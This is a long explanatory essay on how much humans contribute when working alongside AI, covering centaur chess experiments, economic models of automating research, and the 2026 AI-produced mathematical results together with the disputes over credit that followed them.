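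### Centaurs and correspondence players

Chess has a longer record of people working with programs as the gap in skill between them grew. In freestyle chess, players may use any computer help, and a team of person and program is called a centaur. Eight large freestyle tournaments, open to people, programs and centaurs, took place online between 2005 and 2008, when programs could already beat the best human players. According to *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2025), centaurs consistently finished first.

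Tournament victories are good evidence that centaurs could beat lone programs, but they don't show what the people contributed. Some centaurs consulted several programs, so part of their advantage may have come from combining machines. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, later wrote that handling several programs well could make up for weaker chess. His view fits a finding by Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, cited by Shoresh and Loewenstein, that success in ordinary human tournaments did not predict success as a centaur.

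In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, compared the moves in 850 freestyle performances with those in 849 performances by computers playing alone in the same years. He assessed the moves with Stockfish 4, a stronger engine from 2013. Freestyle players took 8 of the top 10 places, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100 when performances were ranked by the share of moves that matched Stockfish's choice. But their average error was slightly larger than the computers', whether or not Regan adjusted for how one-sided the position was.

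The computers' good results on errors came mainly from matches run by CEGT, a group that tests chess engines. Those matches generally allowed more time per move than the freestyle events, which may explain part of the difference. The matching measure also has a weakness, because it counts a move as a miss whenever Stockfish would have played something else, even if the human idea was better. Still, the freestyle teams often chose moves that a stronger engine would recommend years later, which is respectable evidence of synergy when programs were superhuman but still made mistakes that a careful team could find.

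Wins in correspondence chess became rarer as engines improved further. Players have days to think about each move, and the international federation's rules let them use engines. Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world championship, describes the change in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*. Hans Berliner won the fifth championship with 12 more wins than losses. Edwards won his with two more, and one of his wins came from an opponent's clerical error. Strong events now regularly end without a single win.

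In older games, Edwards could still find moves that engines missed. In one game, engines recommended a line that left White a pawn ahead, but Black could then block the position and draw. Edwards worked out that a different rook move led to a winning endgame, too far ahead for the engines of the time to calculate, and he won. Once much stronger engines based on neural networks appeared, he thought people's main remaining hope might be to manoeuvre slowly for dozens of moves in blocked positions. He tried this in the world final but had to settle for a draw, because his plan would have run into the rule that ends a game after 50 moves without a capture or pawn move.

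The players may be adding something even when they draw game after game. If both sides play well enough to draw, a player who prevents an occasional engine error gets the same result as one who copies every move. There is also no engine playing alone to compare them with. But the draws mean that whatever the players still know rarely wins them a game.

### Building a centaur from two programs

To study the problem under controlled conditions, Shoresh and Loewenstein simulated the human partner with Maia, a neural network that other researchers had trained on human games to play like a strong club player. They paired it with Leela, a network that had learned only by playing against itself and has a distinctly unhuman style. The pair played 1,000 games against the chess engine Stockfish.

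If Maia and Leela wanted the same move, the team played it. If they disagreed, a third program, called the manager, chose between their moves. The score counts a win as 1 and a draw as half, divided by the number of games. In the first experiment, the two players were about equally strong:

| Who chose the moves | Score |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.3515 |
| Maia alone | 0.3995 |
| Expert manager, search depth 1 | 0.4775 |
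| Expert manager, best result at greater depths | 0.501 |
| Trained manager | 0.5435 |
| Oracle | 0.799 |

The expert manager was a stronger version of Stockfish that picked whichever of the two proposed moves it rated higher. It produced clear synergy, but making it a better chess player added little. At depth 15, it would have scored 0.942 by itself against the same opponent, yet its team stayed at about 0.5. Shoresh and Loewenstein attribute this to the "curse of knowledge". The expert rated each move as though it would play the rest of the game itself, so it favoured positions that Maia and Leela could not play well.

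The trained manager received no chess instruction. It chose which partner to trust from the position alone, without seeing the two proposed moves. During training, whenever Maia and Leela disagreed, the researchers played the game out from each move, and the manager learned from the results. It beat the expert, which suggests that knowing one's partners can matter more than being better than them at the task. But the manager did learn some chess, since it attended more to pieces under attack, so a person with no knowledge of the game would probably struggle in the same role.

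The manager's skill was hard to describe. In the early 1980s, researchers could say that machines were better at tactics and people at judging pawn structures. But when Shoresh and Loewenstein checked 15 features of the position, including material, mobility and king safety, none explained much of the manager's choices. A simple formula combining the features picked the same player every time. A person working with a chess machine would therefore have no easy rule for when to overrule it.

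The oracle was a benchmark that no real team could use. For each disagreement, it simulated the rest of the game after each move, with full access to the opponent's replies, and chose the move with the better outcome. It was an approximation, so a perfect version might score higher. But some of its advantage came from access to the opponent's future moves, which is unrelated to Maia's or Leela's strengths.

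Shoresh and Loewenstein then paired the same Maia with three successively stronger versions of Leela. They strengthened the opponent too, so that Leela alone always scored about half. The expert and the trained manager both still beat Leela alone at the smallest gap, but neither did at the two larger ones. The oracle kept a considerable advantage throughout, although it relied on Maia only occasionally. Shoresh and Loewenstein infer that Maia's useful contributions had become "a small kernel of high-impact decisions", which are hard for a manager to learn because there are so few examples.

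This is much the same problem as in the worked example, where the AI is strong and the human has six useful answers in a thousand. In the simulation, though, even a rare contribution can be valuable, because a single move may decide a game. The simulation is limited because Maia matches real players' moves only a little over half the time, the manager was trained for one team and opponent, and the partners could not discuss their plans. Real centaurs could ask an engine to explore a line, compare several engines and change their minds.

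### The boundary moves

Ciancarini and Pareschi, whose formula for synergy appeared earlier, use the term "dynamic complementarity boundary" for the line between tasks on which a human–AI team outperforms either partner alone and tasks that the stronger partner does at least as well alone. The boundary shifts as AI improves, but also when people change how they divide the work or who makes the final decision.

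*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect such a boundary. In its model, people use AI advice imperfectly, so the harm from misusing a weak AI's advice can outweigh the benefit, while a very strong AI does better without the person. The pair can outperform both partners working alone only if there is a range in which the AI is strong enough to help but not yet strong enough to do better alone. That range narrows as the partners' information overlaps more. When the overlap is small, even a weak AI can help, and the only limit is the point at which the AI does better alone.

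Ciancarini and Pareschi note that as chess engines became stronger than people, chess ability predicted less of a human-engine team's success, and skill at selecting and configuring engines became more important. But that advantage can shrink too. Edwards writes that most correspondence players now have affordable access to powerful computers, the same kinds of databases and the same leading engines. With so much overlap, a player has few ways left to find information that the opponent's machine lacks.

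People may keep an advantage for longer in fields other than chess. Chess has closed rules and a fixed goal, so nobody has to decide what counts as success, and everything that matters is on the board. Elsewhere, a doctor may have noticed something about a patient that nobody wrote down, or a shop manager may know that a nearby road is about to close. They can use what they know to correct even a very capable AI, until someone gives the AI that information.

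But learning when to overrule a machine is unusually easy in chess, because each game ends with a clear result. Shoresh and Loewenstein could collect more than 28,000 opening positions and play out their programs' disagreements to see which program was right. A research group that overrules an AI's choice of project may wait years to learn whether it was right, and it will rarely find out what would have happened if it had followed the AI's advice.

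## What happens to the human part of a project when the rest speeds up?

Even a person who overrules an AI only when it is wrong needs time to do so, and that time matters more as the AI gets faster. The American computer designer Gene Amdahl made the general point in 1967, in an argument about computers with many processors. Speeding up one part of a job leaves the other parts as slow as before, so the slow parts come to set the pace. Suppose people do a share s of the work, measured by how long it used to take, and AI does the rest k times faster. By Amdahl's law, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

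1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

Suppose a research project used to take ten working days. People still do one day of the work, choosing the question and judging the results, and AI takes over the other nine. The human share, s, is therefore 0.1.

| AI's speed on its part | Speed-up of the project | Human share of elapsed time | Speed-up if AI also did the human part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times faster | 5.3 | 53% | 10 |
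| 100 times faster | 9.2 | 92% | 100 |
| 1,000 times faster | 9.9 | 99% | 1,000 |

The project can never run more than ten times faster while it includes the human day, so that day is the most valuable part to improve. When AI is 100 times faster, doubling its speed again raises the project's speed-up only from 9.2 to 9.6. Halving the time people take instead raises it to about 17, so a laboratory should pay well for anyone who can do that.

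But the same arithmetic makes it attractive to give the human's day of work to AI. This nearly doubles the project's speed when AI is ten times faster, and makes the project almost 11 times faster when AI is 100 times faster. A laboratory might accept worse work in exchange for the larger gain. Even if AI's poorer choice of questions halved the share of projects worth doing, the laboratory would still get more than five times as many good ones, provided it could tell them from the bad ones.

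These figures cover a single project from start to finish. Researchers don't have to sit idle while AI works on one project, because they can turn to another. Human time still limits how much the laboratory can produce. If each project needs a day of one researcher's time, ten researchers can't finish more than ten projects a day.

Amdahl's law also assumes that nothing can replace the human day. In practice, a laboratory might run a hundred cheap experiments instead of thinking hard about which one to run. Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, allows for such trade-offs in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). In his model, progress depends on the share of research tasks that machines do, how well they do them, and how much each task holds back the others. Suppose machines do 90% of the tasks and go from barely worth using to infinitely productive.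 With the strictest bottlenecks, progress becomes ten times faster, as it does under Amdahl's law. With milder bottlenecks (θ = −1 in his notation), it becomes 100 times faster.

Jones also shows how the returns to better AI shrink. A 1% improvement in the machines speeds up progress by 1% times their share of research spending, so by a third of 1% if they take up a third of the budget. As machines improve, their work gets cheaper relative to human work and their share of spending falls, so the next 1% improvement speeds up progress by less.

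### The last task left to a person

A person with fewer tasks can also do each of them better, which is the main idea of *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026). The paper builds on a 1993 theory by the economist Michael Kremer, named after the O-ring, a rubber seal whose failure caused the space shuttle Challenger to break apart. In an O-ring model, the qualities of the tasks multiply, so one badly done task spoils the whole product.

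Alex Imas and a co-author explain the mechanism in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, and a two-task example is enough to show it. Suppose a researcher has eight hours to split between designing an experiment and interpreting its results, and each hour spent on a task adds one unit to its quality.

| How the two tasks get done | Output |
|---|---|
| Researcher does both, four hours each | 4 × 4 = 16 |
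| AI designs at quality 2, researcher interprets | 2 × 8 = 16 |
| AI designs at quality 4, researcher interprets | 4 × 8 = 32 |
| AI designs at quality 10, researcher interprets | 10 × 8 = 80 |
| AI designs at quality 10 and interprets at quality 7 | 10 × 7 = 70 |
| AI does both at quality 10 | 10 × 10 = 100 |

When AI takes over design, the researcher has twice as long to interpret, so output doesn't fall even if the AI is only half as good at design as the researcher was. The researcher's time also becomes more valuable as the AI's designs improve. An extra hour of interpretation adds 4 units when the AI designs at quality 4, and 10 units when it designs at quality 10. Labour income can therefore rise when AI takes over part of a job. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that the usual indices of "exposure" to AI, which add up the tasks AI could do, overstate how many people it will displace.

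The researcher's position weakens once AI can also do the last task. While only the researcher can interpret the results, the laboratory produces nothing without them, so it could pay them up to the value of all 80 units, less the cost of the AI. If AI learns to interpret at quality 7, the laboratory can get 70 units without the researcher, who then adds only 10. At quality 8, the researcher adds nothing, despite working as well as before. Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, makes the same point more cautiously. When full automation becomes credible, a worker's contribution may still be growing, but the firm's alternative to employing them has improved, so the effect on wages is hard to predict.

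The number of people who keep their jobs also depends on demand. Imas and a co-author imagine ten workers who each make one calculator a day and then learn to make ten. If demand stays the same, nine of the workers lose their jobs, but if lower prices bring in enough new customers, the firm hires. Research may be closer to the second case, since most laboratories have more questions than they can pursue. More projects would help researchers only as long as each project still needs a researcher.

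Firms also have more reason to automate the last human task than any earlier one. Imas and a co-author suppose that automating a task costs $10 million. If the worker has 19 other tasks, the firm still needs the worker after spending the money, but if this is the only task left, the firm saves the whole salary. Imas and the co-author therefore worry more about lorry drivers, whose job is mainly driving, than about management consultants, whose job has seven or eight parts. But a consultant or researcher whose job shrinks to one or two tasks ends up in a similar position to the driver, and the firm may automate the job soon after a period of rising pay.

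### The cost of handing work back

So far we have considered each task separately, but research tasks follow one another, and passing work between a person and an AI takes time. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) describes a data scientist who defines a question, finds the data, analyses them, drafts a report and presents it. The AI can do the three middle steps as one "chain", using the result of each step in the next, and a person checks only the draft report. If the report is wrong, the AI tries the whole chain again.

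Suppose a data scientist spends 30 minutes requesting and checking a report each time an AI attempts one, and the AI gets the analysis right 90% of the time and the drafting right 90% of the time. Both succeed in 81% of attempts, so a good report takes 30/0.81, or about 37 minutes, of human time on average. Suppose the AI can also find the data, with a 95% success rate. Adding that step to the chain raises the expected time only from 37 to 39 minutes, because the step needs no check of its own, while finding the data by hand would take the data scientist 10 minutes. The AI should therefore do it, even though the person is better at the step in isolation, where the AI's work would need a 15-minute check and take about 16 minutes of the data scientist's time on average.

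If the success rate were 50% instead of 95%, the longer chain would take 74 minutes and the person should keep the step. So an AI can improve for some time without changing who does what, and then one further improvement can shift several steps from the person to the AI at once.

Demirer and colleagues also count the cost of passing work between people. In their example, three specialists do a job at a total cost of 9 if hand-offs are free. With realistic hand-off times, the cost rises to 18.5, and having a single, more versatile worker do the first two tasks becomes slightly cheaper, at 18. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, finds that AI can change how firms divide up jobs without automating anything, just by reducing the context lost in hand-offs.

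There is some evidence for chaining. Demirer and colleagues combined a US database of occupational tasks with records of how people use Anthropic's models, and found that the steps AI did tended to be next to one another. AI did less of the work in jobs where the steps suited to it were scattered, even when the share of suitable steps was the same. Among similar steps in different occupations, AI was more likely to do those whose neighbouring steps it also did. These are correlations, and a language model supplied the order of the steps in each occupation, so the evidence is only suggestive.

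If the theory is right, a person adds the most overhead in the middle of a workflow, because each intervention splits a chain of steps in two and adds a check. Human work would tend to move to the ends, where people choose the question and accept or reject the result. Gowers's result was already produced this way. He chose the question, the model did the work, and Rajagopal checked the result. Weston and Foerster want people involved at every stage, but that would have to improve the result enough to justify the extra hand-offs.

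### Comparative advantage and its price

Economists have a standard reason to expect work for people even if AI is better at everything. Suppose an AI system can analyse 100 data sets or review 10 papers in an hour, while a person can analyse 2 data sets or review 1 paper. For each paper it reviews, the AI gives up analysing 10 data sets, while the person gives up only 2. The person therefore has a comparative advantage in reviewing, even though the AI is far faster at both tasks.

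If the person spends an eight-hour day reviewing eight papers, the AI saves 48 minutes, enough to analyse 80 data sets. The person could have analysed only 16 in the whole day, so both do better when the person reviews.

The value of the person's day depends on the value of those 48 minutes. If there is only one AI system and it has more work than it can do, they may be worth a lot. But if anyone can start another copy, they are worth only what it costs to run one for that long. The person's day saves $800 if a copy costs $1,000 an hour to run, but only $4 if it costs $5 an hour. The person's comparative advantage is the same in both cases, but $4 a day is too little to live on.

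Comparative advantage doesn't keep AI out of reviewing either. In slides for a talk, also titled *We Wont Be Missed*, the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo imagines AI making bread and people making wine, as David Ricardo's nineteenth-century theory of trade might seem to recommend. As computing power grows, bread piles up while the supply of wine stays the same, and it soon makes sense to have some of the AI make wine. In Ricardo's theory too, a country much larger than its trading partner makes both goods.

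### Restrepo's economy

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, turns this argument into a model of the whole economy. He assumes that AI can do every kind of useful work at some finite cost in computing power, or compute, and that the supply of compute grows without limit. The amount of any kind of work that gets done is

X = L + Q/α

where L is human labour, Q is the compute spent on that work, and α is the compute needed to replace one unit of labour. If α is 50, then 10 hours of human work and 500 units of compute get the same amount done.

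Restrepo then separates *bottleneck* work from *supplementary* work. Output can't keep growing without more bottleneck work, unless the value of that work rises without limit. He says this might include producing energy, advancing science and making decisions. Supplementary work is useful, but the economy can grow without more of it. He suggests crafts, hospitality and judicial work as examples, and adds that academic economics may be another.

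AI eventually does every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it too. If a bottleneck task were left to people alone, each extra hour of it would become more valuable as everything else grew, until that hour was worth more than the compute needed to replace it. Supplementary work may never become that valuable, so some of it can stay entirely human.

When all work is bottleneck work, total output approaches

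Y = A(Q + H)

where Q is now all the compute in the economy, H is the compute it would take to replace all human workers, and A is the output from one unit of compute. The plus sign is the important part. Autor (2026), in *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, sets this formula beside an ordinary one in which compute and labour are multiplied together. When they multiply, output falls to zero if everybody stops working, and a worker's contribution grows along with the economy. When they are added, a worker contributes a fixed amount however large the economy becomes.

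In Restrepo's model, wages do not fall to zero. They settle at the value of the compute that a person's work saves, because that compute can be used for something else. Supplementary work that stays human pays less than this, since otherwise it would be worth automating. But labour's share of total income is at most H/(Q + H), where H is the compute needed to replace all human work and Q is the compute available. If H is 100, the share is at most 10% when Q is 900 and at most 0.1% when Q is 99,900.

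Restrepo models scientific work separately, as raising the level of technology, which multiplies all other output. Technology grows faster with more scientific work and more slowly as ideas become harder to find, which happens at a rate set by a number β. Without AI that can do this work, researchers do it, so population growth limits progress in the long run. With such AI, technology eventually grows at the growth rate of compute divided by β. If β were 2 and compute grew by 20% a year, technology would grow by a steady 10% a year, with no sudden explosion.

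This result depends on Restrepo's strong assumptions that all scientific work is bottleneck work and that AI can do every part of it at a finite cost. He models what would follow if AI could choose research questions and judge what a surprising result means, but he doesn't examine whether it could.

The path to that point could be smooth or rough. If compute is scarce, AI takes over tasks gradually as it becomes cheap enough to use. If compute is plentiful but nobody yet knows how to automate a task, people who can do it may earn a large premium until somebody works out how. The researcher in the two-task example is in a similar position.

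### Objections to the model

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), who discussed Restrepo's paper at the conference where he presented it, doubt in *Discussion* that compute can replace every kind of work. People watch athletes partly because the athletes are human and have to struggle, so no amount of computing produces quite the same thing. Restrepo replies in his slides that such work is unlikely to be a bottleneck because its value depends on culture. He gives the example of the American football star Tom Brady, who would have been poor had he been Colombian. Thompson and colleagues also show that the economy could keep growing even if AI did only some kinds of work, as long as those were enough to sustain growth. Work that only people can do may therefore survive even if growth does not require people.

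They also object that labour and compute are not the only scarce inputs. A shortage of rare earth minerals, for example, could hold back growth however good AI became. Research has many limits of this kind, such as cells that take weeks to grow, and they weaken the incentive to remove people. Suppose two days of the ten-day project are spent waiting for an experiment that can't be sped up, one day is human work, and AI does the other seven days' work 100 times faster. The project then runs about 3.3 times faster, or 4.8 times faster if AI does the human day's work too. Removing the person therefore makes it only about 1.5 times faster, compared with almost 11 times when there was no waiting. For this reason alone, people might keep their place longer in laboratory biology than in mathematics, even if they were no better at biology.

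Restrepo proves that workers as a group would earn more than in an economy with no AI, provided compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. Thompson and colleagues reply that today's economy is already partly automated, so this comparison doesn't show that workers would earn more than they do now. Wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert parts of people's jobs. Thompson and colleagues add that the owners of AI might gain enough political power to stop paying workers what their work is worth.

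Their last objection is about timing. Annual improvement in microprocessors fell from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–2018, though they note that the parallel chips used for AI kept improving for longer. They also cite a computer vision study estimating that people would remain cheaper for some tasks for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. Slower growth in compute would delay Restrepo's end state and make the transition more important, but the economy would still end up there unless that growth stopped.

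### Do human bottlenecks keep appearing?

The deeper disagreement is about whether AI will ever take over the last essential task. In Kellogg Insight's *To Thrive Alongside AI, Find the Bottlenecks* (2026), Benjamin Jones points out that a computer can run a statistical regression on a million data points in a minute, which would take him a lifetime by hand. Yet our understanding of economics has improved far less than that, because other tasks held it back. He sees nothing in history to suggest that machines could suddenly replace all labour, and notes that nobody foresaw jobs such as satellite engineer. He is more afraid of mediocre AI that is just cheap enough to replace people but not good enough to make anything much better or cheaper.

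Charles Jones of Stanford makes a similar argument about research in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). He writes that computers invert matrices at great speed, while people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl treat human judgment as indispensable for weighing trade-offs and guessing at explanations, especially where data are sparse. But they assume this from the start, so their analysis can't show that AI will remain worse at these tasks.

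Charles Jones has also tried, with Christopher Tonetti, to measure how much such "weak links" matter. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), they estimate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, they would have missed out on 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023. Making machines better at the tasks they already did contributed much less than extending them to new ones. If this pattern continues, with AI speeding up research as well as production, they project that economic growth will reach only 2.5% a year by 2075. In a much faster scenario, where the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, growth explodes around 2060, after AI takes over the last weak links. The figures are preliminary and rely on ChatGPT's estimates of when each task was automated.

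This history is good evidence that slow tasks hold back the whole, but weaker evidence that people will always have some of those tasks, because the growth came from machines taking them over one after another. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), every task depends on the others in the same way, yet machines eventually do all of them, because they keep improving at the next task in line as fast as at those they already do. New tasks will surely appear, but they protect human work only if people are better at them than machines when they arrive, or can do them more cheaply. Earlier machines had to be redesigned for each new purpose, whereas a general AI system might start on a new task the same day people do.

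The two sides make opposite predictions about labour's share of income. According to Autor's summary of the Jones and Tonetti model, if some essential task permanently needs people, growth falls back to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which people themselves improve, and almost all income eventually goes to labour. In Restrepo's model, labour eventually receives almost none of the income.

### Employed without being missed

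While automation is incomplete, salaries may be a poor guide to whether people are still essential. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) analyses an economy close to full automation and finds that total labour income can collapse because there are fewer jobs, even while the average remaining job still pays well. A small group of well-paid researchers could therefore be essential to a project, or their work could just cost less than the compute that would replace it.

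Asking what would happen if human scientists all stopped working makes it easier to judge how much they matter. If the scientists in Restrepo's model do 1% of all research, measured in compute, and β is 2, their permanent departure would leave technology about 0.5% less advanced than otherwise, and it would keep improving at the same rate. Their work would still have been useful while they did it, because it freed compute for other uses. But if only these scientists could choose worthwhile questions, and nothing could substitute for that, research would stop when they left, even if choosing questions was only 1% of the work.

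## What did humans contribute to the mathematics AI produced in 2026?

Mathematics is a good place to check whether research still depends on something that only people can do, such as choosing worthwhile questions. AI systems settled several famous mathematical problems in 2026, with human help ranging from a year of expert work to a single prompt.

Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, worked together on equations for fluids. They built on a strategy that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed in Spain. Alpöge later worked with Claude, Anthropic's model, on the Riemann hypothesis. Jarred Sumner, who prompted Claude in the first case below, also works at Anthropic but is not a mathematician.

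| Result | Problem | Approach | Argument | Checking | Explaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros of the zeta function, August | Sumner set a harder one; Claude found this one on the way | Claude | Claude | Claude, Lean and mathematicians | Claude, then Anthropic's mathematicians |
| Euler equations, August–September | Alpöge and Buckmaster | Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's strategy | AI models with Alpöge and Buckmaster | Lean and the two authors | Alpöge and Buckmaster, from AI drafts |
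| Navier–Stokes equations, September | OpenAI staff | AI agents, with direction from staff | AI agents | Lean | OpenAI |
| 372 problems, October | OpenAI staff | An OpenAI model | The same model | Lean, for some papers | The same model |
| Riemann hypothesis, November | Alpöge | Alpöge chose the setting | Mostly Claude | Lean | Nobody yet |

AI supplied much or all of the argument in every row. The cases differ most in who chose the approach, and the published accounts are hardest to trust on that point.

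### A record from a non-mathematician's prompts

The zeros of the Riemann zeta function, the inputs at which it equals zero, determine how the prime numbers are distributed. The Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, states that all the zeros that matter for this lie on one vertical line, called the critical line. Before August 2026, mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of these zeros lie on it. An unreleased research version of Claude raised the proven share to 67.2%.

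Sumner had asked Claude to solve the Riemann hypothesis itself. According to Anthropic, Claude first tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. Sumner told it to try again, and Claude spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, copies of the model that each work on a written brief. The two sessions used 31 million output tokens (fragments of text). Sumner mostly sent encouragement such as "keep going" and left the mathematical choices to Claude.

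A longer record, Anthropic's *How the two-thirds argument was found*, describes the human part as "thin in content and decisive in direction". Claude wrote it from the session's logs, and no human edited it. Early on, Sumner offered three mathematical suggestions, but none of them led to progress. About 21 hours in, when nearly everything had failed, he sent his most useful message, which asked for "more ideas and directions". The copy of Claude running the search then sent a subagent to look for an upper limit on the number of zeros off the line.

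The subagent found that this route gave no useful limit, but that the same bookkeeping in reverse gave a lower limit on the number of zeros on the line. The last step is short enough to follow. Zeros off the line come in pairs, so let N be the number of zeros in some range, s the number on the line and p the number of pairs off it. Leaving aside repeated zeros and small errors, s + 2p = N. The subagent showed that s + p is at least three quarters of N, and therefore

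s = 2(s + p) − (s + 2p) ≥ 2 × ¾N − N = ½N

A half already beat the record. Claude first thought the claim was probably wrong, and it asked three subagents to find the error. After they found none that mattered, Sumner wrote "Push it to ⅔." Claude had predicted this request three minutes earlier. It had also worked out that replacing three quarters with five sixths would be enough, since 2 × 5/6 − 1 = 2/3, but it was wrong about which method would achieve this. Another subagent ignored the method Claude suggested and reached two thirds with a new matrix inequality. A refinement raised the figure to 67.2%.

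By the counterfactual test, Sumner made a large difference. Claude began the session by saying that none of its surviving ideas was even a partial proof, and it would probably have stopped there without more prompting. But the messages that mattered took no mathematical knowledge to write. A program that sent "keep going" every few hours might have done as well, though nobody has tried one.

*More Than Two Thirds of the Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function* (Claude, 2026) describes the mathematics as the model's own but calls Sumner "in every meaningful sense the paper's human co-author". That is generous to Sumner, since other people contributed far more of the substance before the session began. In 1973 Hugh Montgomery obtained the same two thirds for a closely related count, assuming the Riemann hypothesis. Baluyot, Goldston, Suriajaya and Turnage-Butterbaugh later showed that part of his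 method works without that assumption, and Goldston and Suriajaya asked in print what would follow if the rest did too.

Claude still did more than combine known ideas. Oxford mathematician James Maynard said in Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* that the problem had needed a real new idea and that the paper seemed to provide one. Alpöge and Ralph Furman, another Anthropic mathematician, studied and validated the proof. Two outside experts, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, read the paper.

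### An inherited strategy for fluids

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. The Euler equations are a simpler version for fluids without friction. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow under either set of equations can "blow up", meaning that the speed somewhere grows without limit in a finite time. One form of the question allows a smooth outside force to push the fluid.

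Most specialists attacked the problem with computer simulations. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa instead used pen-and-paper analysis. They built a flow from infinitely many layers that are each well behaved but together blow up. In a post about the new results, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) explains that each layer adds a small, rapidly varying correction, which the existing flow amplifies exponentially until the correction takes over and the next layer can begin. By 2023 Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had a blow-up for a version of the Euler equations, but the outside force became rough when they added the layers together.

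Alpöge and Buckmaster used Claude and OpenAI's Codex to try to make the force smooth. Buckmaster says progress was slow for most of a year, while they worked through the literature and strengthened preliminary results. On 15 August, they had a proof of blow-up with a smooth force for the three-dimensional Euler equations and the related Boussinesq equations. A week later they had verified it in Lean. Buckmaster called the first AI-generated version the most horrendous proof he had ever read, and they spent the following weeks trying to understand it and make it readable. They published on 7 September, earlier than they wanted, because word of their progress had reached OpenAI.

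The final month of work followed a year of preparation and several years of other people's work, though Buckmaster thought the main lesson was that a mathematician and a language model can now do all this in a month. That month may have gone quickly because the two had prepared well, because the models had improved, or both, and Buckmaster's account doesn't separate these.

There is unusually good evidence that the approach came from humans. Buckmaster credits the basic idea to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, and says it did not come from him, Alpöge or a language model. This account reduces his own share of the credit, so he had little reason to exaggerate. Charles Fefferman of Princeton, who wrote the official description of the Navier–Stokes prize problem, also called the two Spanish mathematicians the heroes of the story. The AI-assisted proof could hardly have done without their strategy,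 although neither of them took part in the project.

### How much did people steer OpenAI's agents?

Twelve hours after Buckmaster's announcement, OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can also blow up under a smooth force. This settled one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems chosen by the Clay Mathematics Institute in 2000. About 10,000 agents running in parallel on an unreleased model had found the proof within 88 hours of starting. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said the computing cost several million dollars.

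In his first message to Alpöge about the result, Bubeck wrote that the model had produced it "with very little human input", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*. Buckmaster disputes this. He says OpenAI showed him a prompt and told him the model had been given only the problem statement. He says he then learned during a call that a whole team had worked on the problem, that they had tried easier problems first, and that Codex had helped write the prompt.

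OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a good deal of human direction:

- Staff started the project after hearing a rumour that somebody had solved two of the prize problems.
- They asked some groups of agents to prove that flows stay smooth, and others to prove that flows can blow up.
- They also set easier problems. Nearly 100 agents found a blow-up for the Euler equations, without any outside force, in about 50 hours.
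- Staff then judged Navier–Stokes the most promising target, moved agents to it from the other prize problems and gave them the Euler solution.
- They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and used Codex to collect each group's best ideas and pass them on. The group that found the proof had received such ideas.

Going by this account, the staff supplied no mathematical ideas. Bubeck's phrase may be fair if it refers to the argument, but it leaves out most of what people contributed to the approach. Moving agents to the right problem at the right time is the kind of decision a research director makes. It may have mattered a lot, or only a little if the agents on Navier–Stokes would have found the proof a week later anyway.

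Whether Alpöge and Buckmaster unintentionally contributed to OpenAI's result is also disputed. They had put their drafts into Codex throughout the project, and Buckmaster was struck that OpenAI had solved the version with an outside force, since he knew of almost nobody else taking that approach. He says he doesn't know whether OpenAI used their data and accuses no one of it. OpenAI replies that its researchers and agents saw none of the pair's work before its release and that the proofs differ significantly. It first said it could not rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. In a firmer denial quoted by Smithsonian Magazine, it called it impossible that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months had influenced the system in any way, including through training.

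The choice of route is weak evidence of copying, because the official problem description includes the versions with an outside force, and a team that tried every version would have come to them. There is better evidence that the rumour influenced OpenAI, which says the rumour prompted its project. Without Alpöge and Buckmaster, OpenAI would probably not have spent millions of dollars on these problems that week, so they affected when the rival proof appeared, even if they did not affect its content.

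The argument over credit became personal. Buckmaster alleges that Bubeck wanted Alpöge removed as an author because Alpöge works at Anthropic. Bubeck calls the allegations false, and in his first message he offered Alpöge and Buckmaster all the academic accolades. OpenAI acknowledges that the pair were first to the result on the Euler equations with an outside force, and claims the Navier–Stokes result for itself.

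### Hundreds of results from single prompts

A month later OpenAI released a much larger body of work, produced with much less human direction. On 6 October it posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. The model had been given about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, according to *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI. The Xena Project, which promotes Lean among mathematicians, reports that about 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

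People still had to pose the problems and decide to try them, as Nathanson and Gowers did for the bound described earlier. But for these 372 problems, people contributed almost nothing after the first message. Nobody had to select an approach, notice a dead end or encourage the model to continue.

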